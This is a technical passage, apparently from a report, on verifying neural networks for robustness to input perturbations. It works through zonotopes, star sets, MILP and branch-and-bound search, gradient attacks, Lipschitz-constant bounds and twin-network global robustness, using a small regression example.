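Some requirements relate several outputs. As with class margins, separate ranges may not show whether such a requirement holds, even if each range is exact. Suppose h1 and h2 are themselves the outputs, predicting the loads on two supports of a beam, and the loads must not differ by more than 2. Each output has the exact range [0, 2.5]. Together these ranges allow the pair (2.5, 0), with a difference of 2.5, although the network never produces that pair.

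A reachable set is the set of all output vectors that the network produces from the input region. A zonotope is a convenient shape for enclosing one. It consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. The input box of the example is a zonotope with coefficients e1 and e2:

x1 = 1 + 0.75e1
x2 = 0.75e2

Weighted sums turn zonotopes into zonotopes without any error:

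z1 = 1 + 0.75e1 + 0.75e2
z2 = 1 + 0.75e1 − 0.75e2

For an unsettled ReLU, a common rule uses two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new coefficient for the position between them:

h1 = (5/6)z1 + 5/24 + (5/24)e3
h2 = (5/6)z2 + 5/24 + (5/24)e4

Subtracting gives h1 − h2 = 1.25e2 + (5/24)(e3 − e4). The shared e1 term cancels, so the difference is at most 1.667, which proves that it stays within the limit of 2. CROWN could prove this too if the user appended a layer that computes the difference, but one zonotope can be used to bound many such quantities. For example, the same zonotope bounds the total load h1 + h2 by 3.75, while the separate ranges only give 5 and the true maximum is 3.5.

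A star set generalises the zonotope by allowing any linear constraints on the coefficients, not just the range from −1 to 1, so it can describe any bounded region with flat sides. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, explains why star sets take less computation than storing the region as a list of inequalities. To pass such a list through a layer of weighted sums, a tool has to convert it into a list of corners and back, whereas with a star set it only updates the generators. To cut the set where a pre-activation changes sign, the tool only adds a constraint on the coefficients.

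*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes an exact and an approximate version for image networks. The exact version splits the set at each unsettled ReLU, so the number of sets can become very large. The approximate version keeps a single set by adding one coefficient per unsettled ReLU and confining it to the triangle described above. On the worked example it again gives 1.667. But it must solve linear programs to find the output range, while a zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values.

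Keeping related quantities together also helps with the pairwise requirement, which compares any two nearby inputs. Computing a range for each run and subtracting the ranges ignores how close the inputs are. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) instead propagates bounds on the difference between the two runs at every node. In the example, if two inputs in the box differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, their pre-activations differ by at most 0.2. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4. Subtracting two CROWN ranges would give a bound of 3.5. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers say they used zonotopes of this relational kind to handle the multi-network queries of VNN-LIB 2.0.

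### An early analysis of regression models

Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, were among the first to apply reachable sets to regression as a task of its own. They computed two approximations of the exact reachable set. The over-approximation, RsO, contains every reachable output, so it can prove robustness. The under-approximation, RsU, contains only reachable outputs, so it can prove a violation. The exact set lies between the two, and the distance between them shows how much uncertainty remains.

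At each layer, RsO and RsU split the zonotope by the signs of the pre-activations. RsO uses a closed formula to enclose each piece in a new zonotope with shortened generators. RsU solves a linear program to fit a large zonotope inside each piece. Both then set the negative coordinates to zero, as the ReLU does.

For regression, they standardised inputs and outputs and called a model robust if no output range was wider than the input range. In this report's terms, this is a pairwise requirement with δ = 2ε. Engineers don't have to choose a tolerance, but the requirement assumes that the target should never change faster than the inputs. The worked example fails because its output width is 3 and its input width is 1.5, and it fails even if its true target is 2·x2.

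Kopetzki and Günnemann used tiny regression networks, with one to four hidden layers of 5 to 13 nodes, to predict the age of abalone (a shellfish), house prices and the noise of an aerofoil. Training that penalised wide output ranges narrowed them, but raised the test error from 0.20 to 0.24 on the abalone data and from 0.12 to 0.18 on the aerofoil data. They describe this as no significant loss of accuracy, although the aerofoil error rose by half.

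The number of pieces limits the method. A classifier with five hidden layers of 30 nodes could need up to 2^150 pieces, so the two researchers capped the number and merged or dropped the smallest. Even with a cap of 1,000 pieces, RsU did better than sampling. They also ran a billion corners of the input region through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input image. The resulting pixel ranges were only about half as wide as the RsU ranges, which the network provably reaches, so a tolerance that looks safe after a billion tests can be far too small.

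They also tried an exact method on a classifier with a single hidden layer of four nodes. At ε = 0.02 it had not finished after three days, while RsO took 0.58 milliseconds. This result is weaker evidence against exact methods than it seems, because their code came from the 2019 survey, which had implemented only the slow version based on lists of inequalities and not the one based on star sets.

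### Activations and architectures that current tools handle

Bounding an activation between two lines also works for smooth activations. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the input interval lies on one side of zero, a line through the curve's two end points bounds it from one direction and a tangent bounds it from the other. If the interval includes zero, both lines are tangents that pass through an end point. Zhang and colleagues found that smooth activations added only about 20% to the running time. Exact star-set analysis, by contrast, requires a piecewise linear network.

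Recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sensor histories, often multiply a sigmoid by a tanh. The product depends on two variables, so a tool has to enclose it between planes instead of lines. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) develops planes that enclose the product more tightly.

The table lists what several tools support, according to their developers' own descriptions in Ladner and colleagues' report and in *NNV3* (2026).

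| Tool | Main method | Network types | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and splitting | Convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformer | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes and splitting | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor |
| NNV3 | Star sets | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, graph, neural differential equations | ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, saturating linear |
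| nnenum | Star sets | Networks of linear layers and ReLUs, some residual | ReLU |
| Bright | Linear bounds and splitting | Fully connected, convolutional | ReLU |

Most regression networks for engineering data are well within these limits. The tool can compute a sound bound for any network it supports, but the bound may still be too wide for the tolerance.

### What rounding does to a bound

Rounding affects both the verification tool and the deployed network. It is easier to handle in the tool, which can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes the range slightly wider but keeps it sound for the ideal network.

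The deployed network's output depends on the number format and the order of additions. For example, evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0 in single precision but the correct 1 in double precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic, CROWN and zonotopes can all enclose the ideal output and still miss the deployed network's output. Its experiments hid sums of this kind in a digit classifier. Accuracy dropped from 98.11% to 0.11% in some computing environments, and every verifier tested missed at least two of the four hidden triggers. The same method could move a regression network's prediction by any amount.

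The effect of rounding is usually tiny unless someone has tampered with the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for rounding failures in three normally trained image classifiers that had been certified by a method that assumes real arithmetic. He found none among the test images at the usual input radii. He found failures for specially constructed inputs, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. After he deliberately added very large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, 24 of the digit network's 9,549 certified test images had a counterexample.

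Murray's remedy, bounding the rounding error separately, carries over easily to regression. If the deployed output is within ρ of the ideal output everywhere in the region, the deployed output deviation is at most the ideal bound plus 2ρ. The engineer then checks that this total is no more than δ. The bound ρ must be tight. Murray reports that GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding, lost most of its single-precision certificates on most of the models because its rounding allowance was too large.

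The alternative is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. The best run without a wrong answer, by a tool called ESBMC, settled 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

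## Exact search for the largest deviation

The bounds computed so far leave the worked example undecided. The output reaches 1.5 at (1, 0.75), α-CROWN proves that it never exceeds about 1.667, and the tolerance δ = 1.6 lies in between. Exact search closes such a gap by splitting the problem until the network is simple enough to bound tightly in each case. The method is complete, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

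### A verdict or a number

An exact tool can either check whether any input in the region moves the output by more than δ or find the largest possible deviation. The check is usually easier because the tool can stop at the first counterexample and drop any case whose bound is already within δ. However, the result applies to only one value of δ.

Once the largest deviation is known, the network can be checked against any tolerance δ. In the example the largest deviation is 1.5, so the network passes at δ = 1.6 with 0.1 to spare and fails at any δ below 1.5. Specialists who are still refining the tolerance can therefore change δ without a new search. The worst input also shows which combination of input errors moves the output furthest.

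Bunel, Lu and colleagues connect the two questions in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) by adding layers to the network that reduce any requirement to a single output, which must stay positive. In the example, that output is the smaller of 1.6 − y and 1.6 + y. The requirement holds if the output's minimum over the box is positive, and the size of that minimum is the slack.

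Bisection can also find the largest deviation through repeated yes-or-no queries. If the deviation lies between 1.5 and 1.667, five queries at successive midpoints narrow the interval to a width of about 0.005.

### Encoding the network for a solver

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has a linear objective and linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. The input box and the weighted sums are already linear. For each unsettled ReLU, with a pre-activation z between l and u, the encoding adds a binary variable t and four constraints:

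h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·t
h ≤ z − l·(1 − t)

If t = 1, the second and fourth lines force h = z. If t = 0, the first and third lines force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The variable t therefore indicates which piece of the ReLU is active, and the encoding is exact.

To find the output range, a solver maximises y under these constraints and then minimises it. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) solves these two problems for each output, but on a smaller network whose weights are intervals. This makes the search easier but widens the computed range.

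For the yes-or-no question, the constraints on the two binary indicators that Ducoffe and colleagues give each output are:

if s⁺ = 1, then y ≥ f(x0) + δ
if s⁻ = 1, then y ≤ f(x0) − δ
s⁺ + s⁻ ≥ 1

With several outputs, the last line adds up all the indicators, so one query covers all 81 Airbus stresses, while finding all their exact ranges would take 162 optimisations. Bounds on y let us rewrite the conditions as ordinary linear constraints. In the example, interval arithmetic shows that y is at least −2.5, so the first condition becomes y ≥ 1.6 − 4.1·(1 − s⁺). When s⁺ = 0, this only requires y ≥ −2.5, which is always true.

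Any valid l and u give the same exact answer, but their values strongly affect the search, so bound propagation is useful even to an exact solver. Solvers begin by letting t take any value from 0 to 1. The four constraints then describe the same triangle that limited α-CROWN, and the upper bound on y is again 1.667. If the encoding used l = −100 and u = 100 instead of −0.5 and 2.5, this initial bound would be 50.75.

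Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, another option, combine a search over logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. A simple encoding writes each ReLU as "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0", but Albarghouthi explains that the solver may then consider every combination of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids many of these splits by extending the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It lets h temporarily differ from max(0, z), repairs mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, the depth of nested splits stayed well below 300.

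Smooth activations need an approximation before either kind of solver can handle them. One option replaces a sigmoid or tanh with several straight pieces, each with an error band, and uses one binary variable per piece. The resulting range is sound but no longer exact.

### Branch and bound on the worked example

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and computes a bound for each. In the example, the initial upper bound of 1.667 occurs at (0.75, 0.75) with t1 = 2/3. This value is not allowed, so the solver splits on the first ReLU. For the lower bound, it splits on the second ReLU.

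| Side | Case | Consequence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | z1 ≥ 0 | h1 = z1 and h2 ≥ z2 | y ≤ 2·x2 ≤ 1.5 |
| Upper | z1 ≤ 0 | h1 = 0 and h2 ≥ 0 | y ≤ 0 |
| Lower | z2 ≥ 0 | h2 = z2 and h1 ≥ z1 | y ≥ 2·x2 ≥ −1.5 |
| Lower | z2 ≤ 0 | h2 = 0 and h1 ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |

The output therefore stays between −1.5 and 1.5, which proves the bound δ = 1.6. The network reaches both −1.5 and 1.5, so the largest deviation is exactly 1.5.

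In a larger network, one split is rarely enough. The algorithm keeps a list of open cases, each with an upper bound on the output, and records the highest output it has found at an actual input. At each step it splits one case and bounds the new ones. It discards any case whose upper bound is no higher than the highest output found, because that case cannot contain a higher one. The search ends when the highest remaining bound and the highest output found differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. For the yes-or-no question, the algorithm compares each bound with the limit instead, so it can discard cases sooner.

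Discarding cases early is essential because the Airbus network's 330 ReLUs allow up to 2^330 (about 10^99) combinations of active and inactive nodes.

MILP solvers can also add cuts, which are constraints that exclude fractional values of t without excluding any real behaviour of the network. The inequality h1 ≤ x1 + (2/3)x2 + 1/4 from the previous section is a cut, and adding it makes the split on z1 unnecessary.

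### Splitting inputs or neurons

A tool can also divide the input box. If it cuts the example's box at x2 = 0 and runs CROWN on each half, z1 is always positive in the upper half and CROWN gives y ≤ 1.5 there. In the lower half it gives y ≤ 1/3. By symmetry, the lower bounds are −1/3 and −1.5, so this one cut proves the limit δ = 1.6 in both directions. Cutting at x1 = 1 works less well, because CROWN's upper bound on the left half is still 1.667, which exceeds δ.

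Splitting the input region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds at every node and works with any activation that the tool can bound. The bounds approach the true values as the boxes shrink, so the search eventually determines whether the deviation can exceed δ, except that it may never finish when δ equals the largest deviation. Splitting on neurons always finishes for a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every ReLU has a fixed state.

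Whether it is better to split the inputs or the ReLUs usually depends on the number of inputs. Halving each of two inputs gives four boxes, but halving each of the 216 Airbus inputs would give about 10^65. Bunel and colleagues report that strategies for splitting the input work well on small problems but require too much computation with many inputs or perform poorly on convolutional networks. Their rule for choosing which ReLUs to split handled high-dimensional convolutional problems on which earlier methods often failed.

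Theory also suggests that low input dimension should help. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find a network's exact maximum by listing all the regions on which it is linear. With d inputs and k hidden layers of n nodes, there are at most on the order of n^(k·d) regions. For two inputs and two layers of 165 nodes, that is about 7 × 10^8, far below 2^330. For 216 inputs, the formula gives no useful limit.

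Having few inputs does not make the search fast if the network is deep, because k is also in the exponent. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can be substantially faster than this enumeration in the worst case.

### Attacks that push the output up and down

A search needs an output that the network actually produces, close to the maximum or minimum, to compare with its bounds. A gradient attack can often find one quickly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the input in the direction that changes the output fastest, and returns it to the allowed region whenever it leaves. For a regression network, PGD tries to push the output as high as possible and as low as possible in separate runs, whereas for a classifier it tries to lower the margin until another class scores higher.

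At x0 = (1, 0) in the example, the output equals 2·x2, so the gradient is (0, 2). The upward attack raises x2 until it reaches the edge of the box at (1, 0.75), where y = 1.5. The downward attack ends at (1, −0.75), where y = −1.5. An attack on the squared deviation (f(x) − f(x0))² could not start from x0, because the gradient of the squared deviation is zero there. Separate upward and downward runs avoid this problem.

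When a network has several outputs, Ducoffe and colleagues attack each one separately and ignore the effect on the others, because one violation is enough to refute stability. Their networks have 81 outputs, which require up to 162 attacks per test input. With 20 PGD steps per attack, they found counterexamples at 442 of 1,000 test inputs for one network and 448 for another. Exact search confirmed that the attacks had missed no unstable inputs. The researchers caution that more stable networks may need stronger attacks.

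An attack alone cannot prove that it has found the largest deviation, since it may stop at a local peak. It gives only a lower bound, and a proof is needed for an upper bound. In the example, before any splitting, PGD gives a lower bound of 1.5 and α-CROWN gives an upper bound of 1.667. An engineer can already reject a tolerance of δ = 1.4 and accept δ = 1.7. Only a tolerance between the bounds needs more search.

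If an optimisation runs out of time, the answer still lies between the best output found and the highest bound among the open cases. A tool designed for yes-or-no questions may report only a timeout, so engineers who want the interval should check that the tool also returns its bounds.

Counterexamples very close to the tolerance need an extra check because solvers use rounded arithmetic. The organisers of the 2026 verification competition reran the network on every submitted counterexample. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample could refute another tool's proof only if the recomputed output violated the requirement with no numerical allowance.

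### From output range analysis to current tools

Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, made the output range itself the goal. Their tool, Sherlock, returns an interval that contains every possible output and exceeds the true range by at most a chosen precision at each end. To find the upper end, it alternates between a cheap local search and an exact solver:

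1. Sherlock picks an input in the region and follows the gradient upwards. While the same ReLUs stay active, the network is linear, so a linear program can find the best point of the whole piece in one step.
2. When the local search stops improving, Sherlock adds the chosen precision to the best output and uses a MILP solver to check whether any input reaches this higher value.
3. If one does, the local search resumes from there. If none does, the higher value is a proven upper bound.

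Each round raises the best output by at least the chosen precision, so the procedure must end. In the worked example, with a precision of 0.05, the search starts at (0.25, 0.75), where y = 1. The second ReLU is inactive there, so y = x1 + x2, and the linear program moves to (0.75, 0.75), where y = 1.5. The solver then finds that no input reaches 1.55, which is enough to prove the upper side of δ = 1.6.

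Sherlock found output ranges for six networks trained to imitate functions of two inputs, in less than ten minutes each. Reluplex found no range for four of them within an hour. For a controller with three inputs and 500 hidden nodes, Sherlock bounded the output between −2.688 and 3.003 over all the states considered. Dense networks were much harder for Sherlock to solve. Among random networks with ten inputs and five layers of 50 nodes, it solved 99 of 100 when 5% of the weights were non-zero, but none when half the weights were non-zero.

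The comparison with Reluplex is weak evidence about the underlying methods. Reluplex gives only yes-or-no results, so the researchers had to find ranges by bisection, and the version they used was a prototype that often stopped with an error.

A better test of local search is to compare Sherlock with an ordinary MILP solver. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, by the same team, does this on 16 networks with up to 6,845 nodes. On one processor core, Sherlock was faster on the six networks with more than 1,000 nodes, while the plain solver was generally faster on the smaller ones. For a network with 3,057 nodes, Sherlock took 67 minutes and the plain solver about 15 hours. On the largest network, the local search happened to find the maximum immediately and Sherlock finished in under four minutes, whereas the plain solver timed out. All of these networks had few inputs,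 so the results do not show how Sherlock would perform on a network like the Airbus model.

Later tools still combined attacks with proofs but replaced most of the MILP solving. Bunel and colleagues identified linear programs as a bottleneck, since each one takes longer to solve as the network grows and the search may need many of them. The 2026 competition winner, α,β-CROWN, instead computes bounds by fast propagation on graphics processors. Its β-CROWN component adds the condition that defines each case, such as z1 ≥ 0, directly to this propagation. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool still uses a MILP for smaller networks, with α-CROWN supplying l and u.

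### Why exact search is hard for thresholds as well as classes

Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete when the requirement is a set of linear limits on its inputs and outputs. This means a counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem with quickly checkable solutions. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. One part of the original proof was meant to force every input close to 0 or 1, but it allowed every value in between.

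The repaired result covers a network with one hidden layer and a single real output. Sälzer and Lange start from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, in which every clause contains three literals (a variable or its negation). Deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true is a standard NP-complete problem. They represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1 and build a network that computes

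y = Σ |xi − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − cj)

Here cj is the sum of the values of the three literals in clause j. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and for such inputs the second sum is zero only if every clause has a true literal. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if the formula has a solution.

This is already a regression question. The input region is a box with ε = 1/2 around x0 = (1/2, …, 1/2), where the output is 0, and the task is to check a one-sided tolerance: whether the output can rise by n/2. Classification leads to the same kind of question, because a margin is also a single number to compare with a limit.

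Froese and colleagues prove that even estimating a network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. Even then, under a standard assumption, no exact method has a short expected running time for every starting network. Before the noise is added, the output of Soltanalian's network is lowest at the centre of the box, so the lower limit always holds and the result also applies to two-sided tolerances.

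These theorems concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. In practice only the unsettled ReLUs matter, and a smaller ε leaves fewer of them. For one input to a collision-avoidance network, Reluplex took about four hours to prove that the advice stayed the same at ε = 0.1, but six seconds at ε = 0.01.

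## Lipschitz constants and bounds over the whole input domain

Bound propagation and exact search examine one input region at a time, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change anywhere. Engineers can compute it once and then use it for every input. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every x and x′

The smallest such L is the network's steepest slope between any two points. Any larger number is also sound, but gives a looser bound.

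### From a slope to a tolerance

Setting x′ = x0 shows that the output deviation is at most Lε, so the network is locally stable around every input if Lε ≤ δ. The worked example has L = 2 for changes measured in the L∞ norm, as the next subsection shows. With δ = 1.6, it is locally stable around every input, including (1, 0), for any ε up to 0.8.

For a classifier, the bound must also be compared with the margin at each input, because the margin varies. The margin y + 2 in the example also has the constant 2, so the label cannot change for any ε below 1 at (1, 0), but this is guaranteed only for ε below 0.5 at (1, −0.5), where the margin is 1. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version for the L2 norm, in which the label cannot change if Lε is at most the smallest margin divided by √2,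 where L is the constant of the whole vector of scores. The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) computes and stores a separate constant for each pair of scores, then compares these constants with the margins of each new prediction.

A regression network needs only one Lipschitz constant per output. Separate constants are useful when the outputs are different physical quantities, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) can bound any single output.

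### Why multiplying the layers' norms overestimates

The simplest way to find a valid L is to multiply the norms of the layers. The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change. In the L∞ norm, this is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one node. Each node in the first layer of the example has two weights of size 1, so the layer's norm is 2. The output layer also has norm 2, and a ReLU never enlarges a change, so L = 2 × 2 = 4. This bounds the deviation by 4 × 0.75 = 3.0, twice the true value.

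The exact Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over all the linear pieces of the network. For an L∞ input change, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

| Active nodes | Output formula | Gradient | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2·x2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| First only | x1 + x2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Second only | x2 − x1 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

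The constant is therefore 2, and the bound 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 is exact.

The product is loose because it combines worst cases that cannot happen together. If x1 and x2 both rise by 0.75, the first pre-activation rises by 1.5 but the second does not change. The output layer doubles a change only when h1 and h2 move equally far in opposite directions. The product assumes that both nodes move by 1.5, in opposite directions, at the same input. In a deep network, the overestimates multiply. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the product the "trivial bound" and notes that methods for computing the constant exactly take exponential time.

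Even with the exact constant L, the bound Lε can be too loose, because the output moves that far only if the slope stays at its steepest over the whole distance ε. Suppose a network has one small step with a height of 0.1 and a slope of 100, and is flat elsewhere. Then L = 100 and the bound at ε = 0.75 is 75, although the output never moves by more than 0.1.

### Tighter constants from semidefinite programming

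LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, finds a tighter constant by considering all the layers together. For any two inputs, let Δz be the difference between a node's pre-activations and Δh the difference between its outputs. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so Δh lies between 0 and Δz, and therefore

Δh·(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0

LipSDP gives each node i a non-negative weight λi and looks for the smallest ρ for which

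(Δy)² + 2·Σ λi·Δhi·(Δzi − Δhi) ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖²

holds for every possible Δx and Δh. In the real network the sum is never negative, so (Δy)² ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖² and L = √ρ is a valid constant. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix.

The network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which computes the absolute value of x, shows the benefit. Its true constant is 1, but the product of its layer norms is 2. With both weights set to 1, the left-hand side of the LipSDP condition simplifies to

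2·Δx·(Δh1 − Δh2) − (Δh1 − Δh2)²

This is never more than (Δx)², so ρ = 1 and LipSDP finds the exact constant.

LipSDP uses the L2 norm, which is a disadvantage when the input region is a box. In the main worked example, the L2 constant is 2, and even the product of the L2 layer norms gives this value. The corners of the box are about 1.06 from x0 in L2 distance, so the bound on the deviation is about 2.12, too high to prove δ = 1.6. With n inputs, converting the box to an L2 ball multiplies the bound by √n, which is almost 15 for the 216 inputs of the Airbus network.

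The method also takes much longer than multiplying norms. Fazlyab and colleagues tested a version with one weight per node and a faster, looser version with one weight per layer. For a single hidden layer of 500 nodes, the two versions took about 5 and 3 seconds, but for 3,000 nodes they took 735 and 473 seconds. For a network with 500 layers of 100 nodes, they took about 12 and 4 minutes, but only because the researchers split the network into five-layer blocks and multiplied the blocks' constants, which loosens the bound further.

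A third version, LipSDP-Network, also links pairs of nodes. Fazlyab and colleagues present it as the most accurate, but its bounds are not guaranteed. The method assumes that the inequality above still holds when Δz and Δh are replaced by the differences between two nodes' changes. Suppose one pre-activation rises from 0 to 1 and another from −2 to 0. The ReLU outputs change by 1 and 0, so the expression becomes 1·(−1 − 1) = −2 and the inequality fails. Later work avoids this problem by leaving out the links. Xu and Sivaranjani list only the other two versions, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the condition without the links.

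Several groups have made the sound versions faster. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the one large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy. The ECLipsE methods solve a sequence of small problems, and their running time grows linearly with depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), their bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as generally much less scalable than the norm product.

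### Local constants and constants fixed by design

A global constant covers the whole input space, including inputs that are far from x0 or physically impossible, so it can be much larger than a local constant, which covers only one region. In the worked example, both nodes are inactive throughout the box with ε = 0.75 around (−3, 0), so the local constant there is 0, while the global constant is 2.

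Xu and Sivaranjani use this effect by narrowing the range of possible slopes at each node. A settled ReLU, for instance, has a slope of exactly 1 or 0. In their experiments, the bound approached the norm of the gradient at the centre as the region shrank. However, a tool has to compute a new constant for each region, when it could use bound propagation to find the output range directly.

Designers can also fix the constant before training. In a 1-Lipschitz network, every layer has a norm of at most 1 and every activation a slope of at most 1, so the product of the norms cannot exceed 1. Multiplying the output by K makes the guaranteed constant K. To meet a tolerance δ at radius ε, designers set K = δ/ε. In exact arithmetic, the trained network then needs no further verification. For δ = 1.6 and ε = 0.75, K is about 2.13, which is enough to learn the target 2·x2. For δ = 1 with the same ε,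 K is about 1.33, and no such network can follow this target accurately.

This design can leave some of the permitted slope unused because it still relies on the product of the norms. Dividing each layer of the worked example by its L∞ norm of 2 gives a guaranteed constant of 1, but the true constant is 0.5. Randomized smoothing can also limit the slope, by averaging the network's outputs over noisy inputs instead of restricting the layers.

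### Comparing two copies of the network

Engineers often need a guarantee for a domain D of realistic inputs, such as all the speeds and distances that an aircraft can encounter. Global stability means that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for every x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

A global Lipschitz constant L proves that inputs at most ε apart give outputs at most δ apart whenever Lε ≤ δ. Alternatively, a two-copy encoding feeds x to one copy of the network and x′ to another, requires the inputs to be at most ε apart, and bounds the difference between the outputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such a query directly. A MILP solver can find the exact maximum difference, but it needs binary variables for both copies and has to search a much larger region than a small box around a single input x0.

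Subtracting the two copies' output ranges is faster, but it ignores how close the copies' inputs are to each other, so the bound gets looser as the domain grows. If both input variables in the worked example can vary from −10 to 10, the output ranges from −20 to 20. The bound is then 40 even for ε = 0.1, when the output can actually change by at most 0.2.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, solve this by also tracking the difference between the copies at every hidden node. Suppose the inputs of the worked example are at most 0.75 apart. Each pre-activation can then differ by at most 1.5 between the copies. Since Δh always lies between 0 and Δz, two lines enclose it:

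0.5·Δz − 0.75 ≤ Δh ≤ 0.5·Δz + 0.75

Using the upper line for the first node and the lower line for the second gives

Δy ≤ 0.5·(Δz1 − Δz2) + 1.5 = Δx2 + 1.5 ≤ 2.25

This bound holds however large the domain is, because it depends only on the distance between the inputs.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* tightens such bounds by splitting on the sign of Δz. If Δz1 ≥ 0 and Δz2 ≤ 0, then Δy ≤ Δz1 − Δz2 = 2·Δx2 ≤ 1.5, and the other three sign combinations also give at most 1.5. The table compares the methods on inputs at most 0.75 apart in each coordinate.

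| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting output ranges, both inputs from −10 to 10 | 40 |
| Product of L∞ layer norms | 3 |
| Two lines around each node's difference | 2.25 |
| LipSDP, converted from L2 | 2.12 |
| Splitting on the signs of the differences | 1.5 |
| Largest gradient norm | 1.5 |

Wang and colleagues tested their method on regression networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with ε = 0.001.

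| Hidden nodes | Exact largest difference | Their bound | Exact MILP time | Their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0583 | 0.0657 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 16 | 0.0496 | 0.0653 | 0.8 s | 1 s |
| 32 | 0.0481 | 0.0673 | 74 s | 5 s |
| 64 | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 | over 24 h | 50 s |

Where the exact values are known, the bounds are at most 40% above them. On an image classifier with 5,824 hidden nodes, the method took 3.5 hours and bounded the change in one score by 1.521. Attacks on the same score found a change of 0.519, so the true maximum is between these two values.

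Their case study shows how a global bound can support a safety argument. A network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from a small camera image, and a cruise controller uses the estimate. The control analysis found that the system stays safe if the distance error is at most 0.14. The network's own error was at most 0.0730 on the available data, which leaves 0.067 for error caused by image disturbances. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the method proved that this added error is at most 0.0568, so the total is at most 0.1298. The weak point of the argument is the 0.0730, which is the worst error in a dataset and not a proven bound. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation under attacks of up to 2/255, the error never exceeded 0.14. At 10/255, about 17% of simulations reached an unsafe state.

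Newer tools can solve harder problems. On 230 global-stability problems for ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, an earlier tool without splitting solved 42. The method in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* solved 67 of the remaining problems by splitting on differences (Δz), while two versions that split individual ReLUs solved 9 and 12 of them. But on an image classifier with ε = 1/256, splitting on differences solved 5 additional problems, compared with 16 for splitting individual ReLUs. The method is also incomplete, because knowing the sign of Δz does not fix the state of either ReLU.

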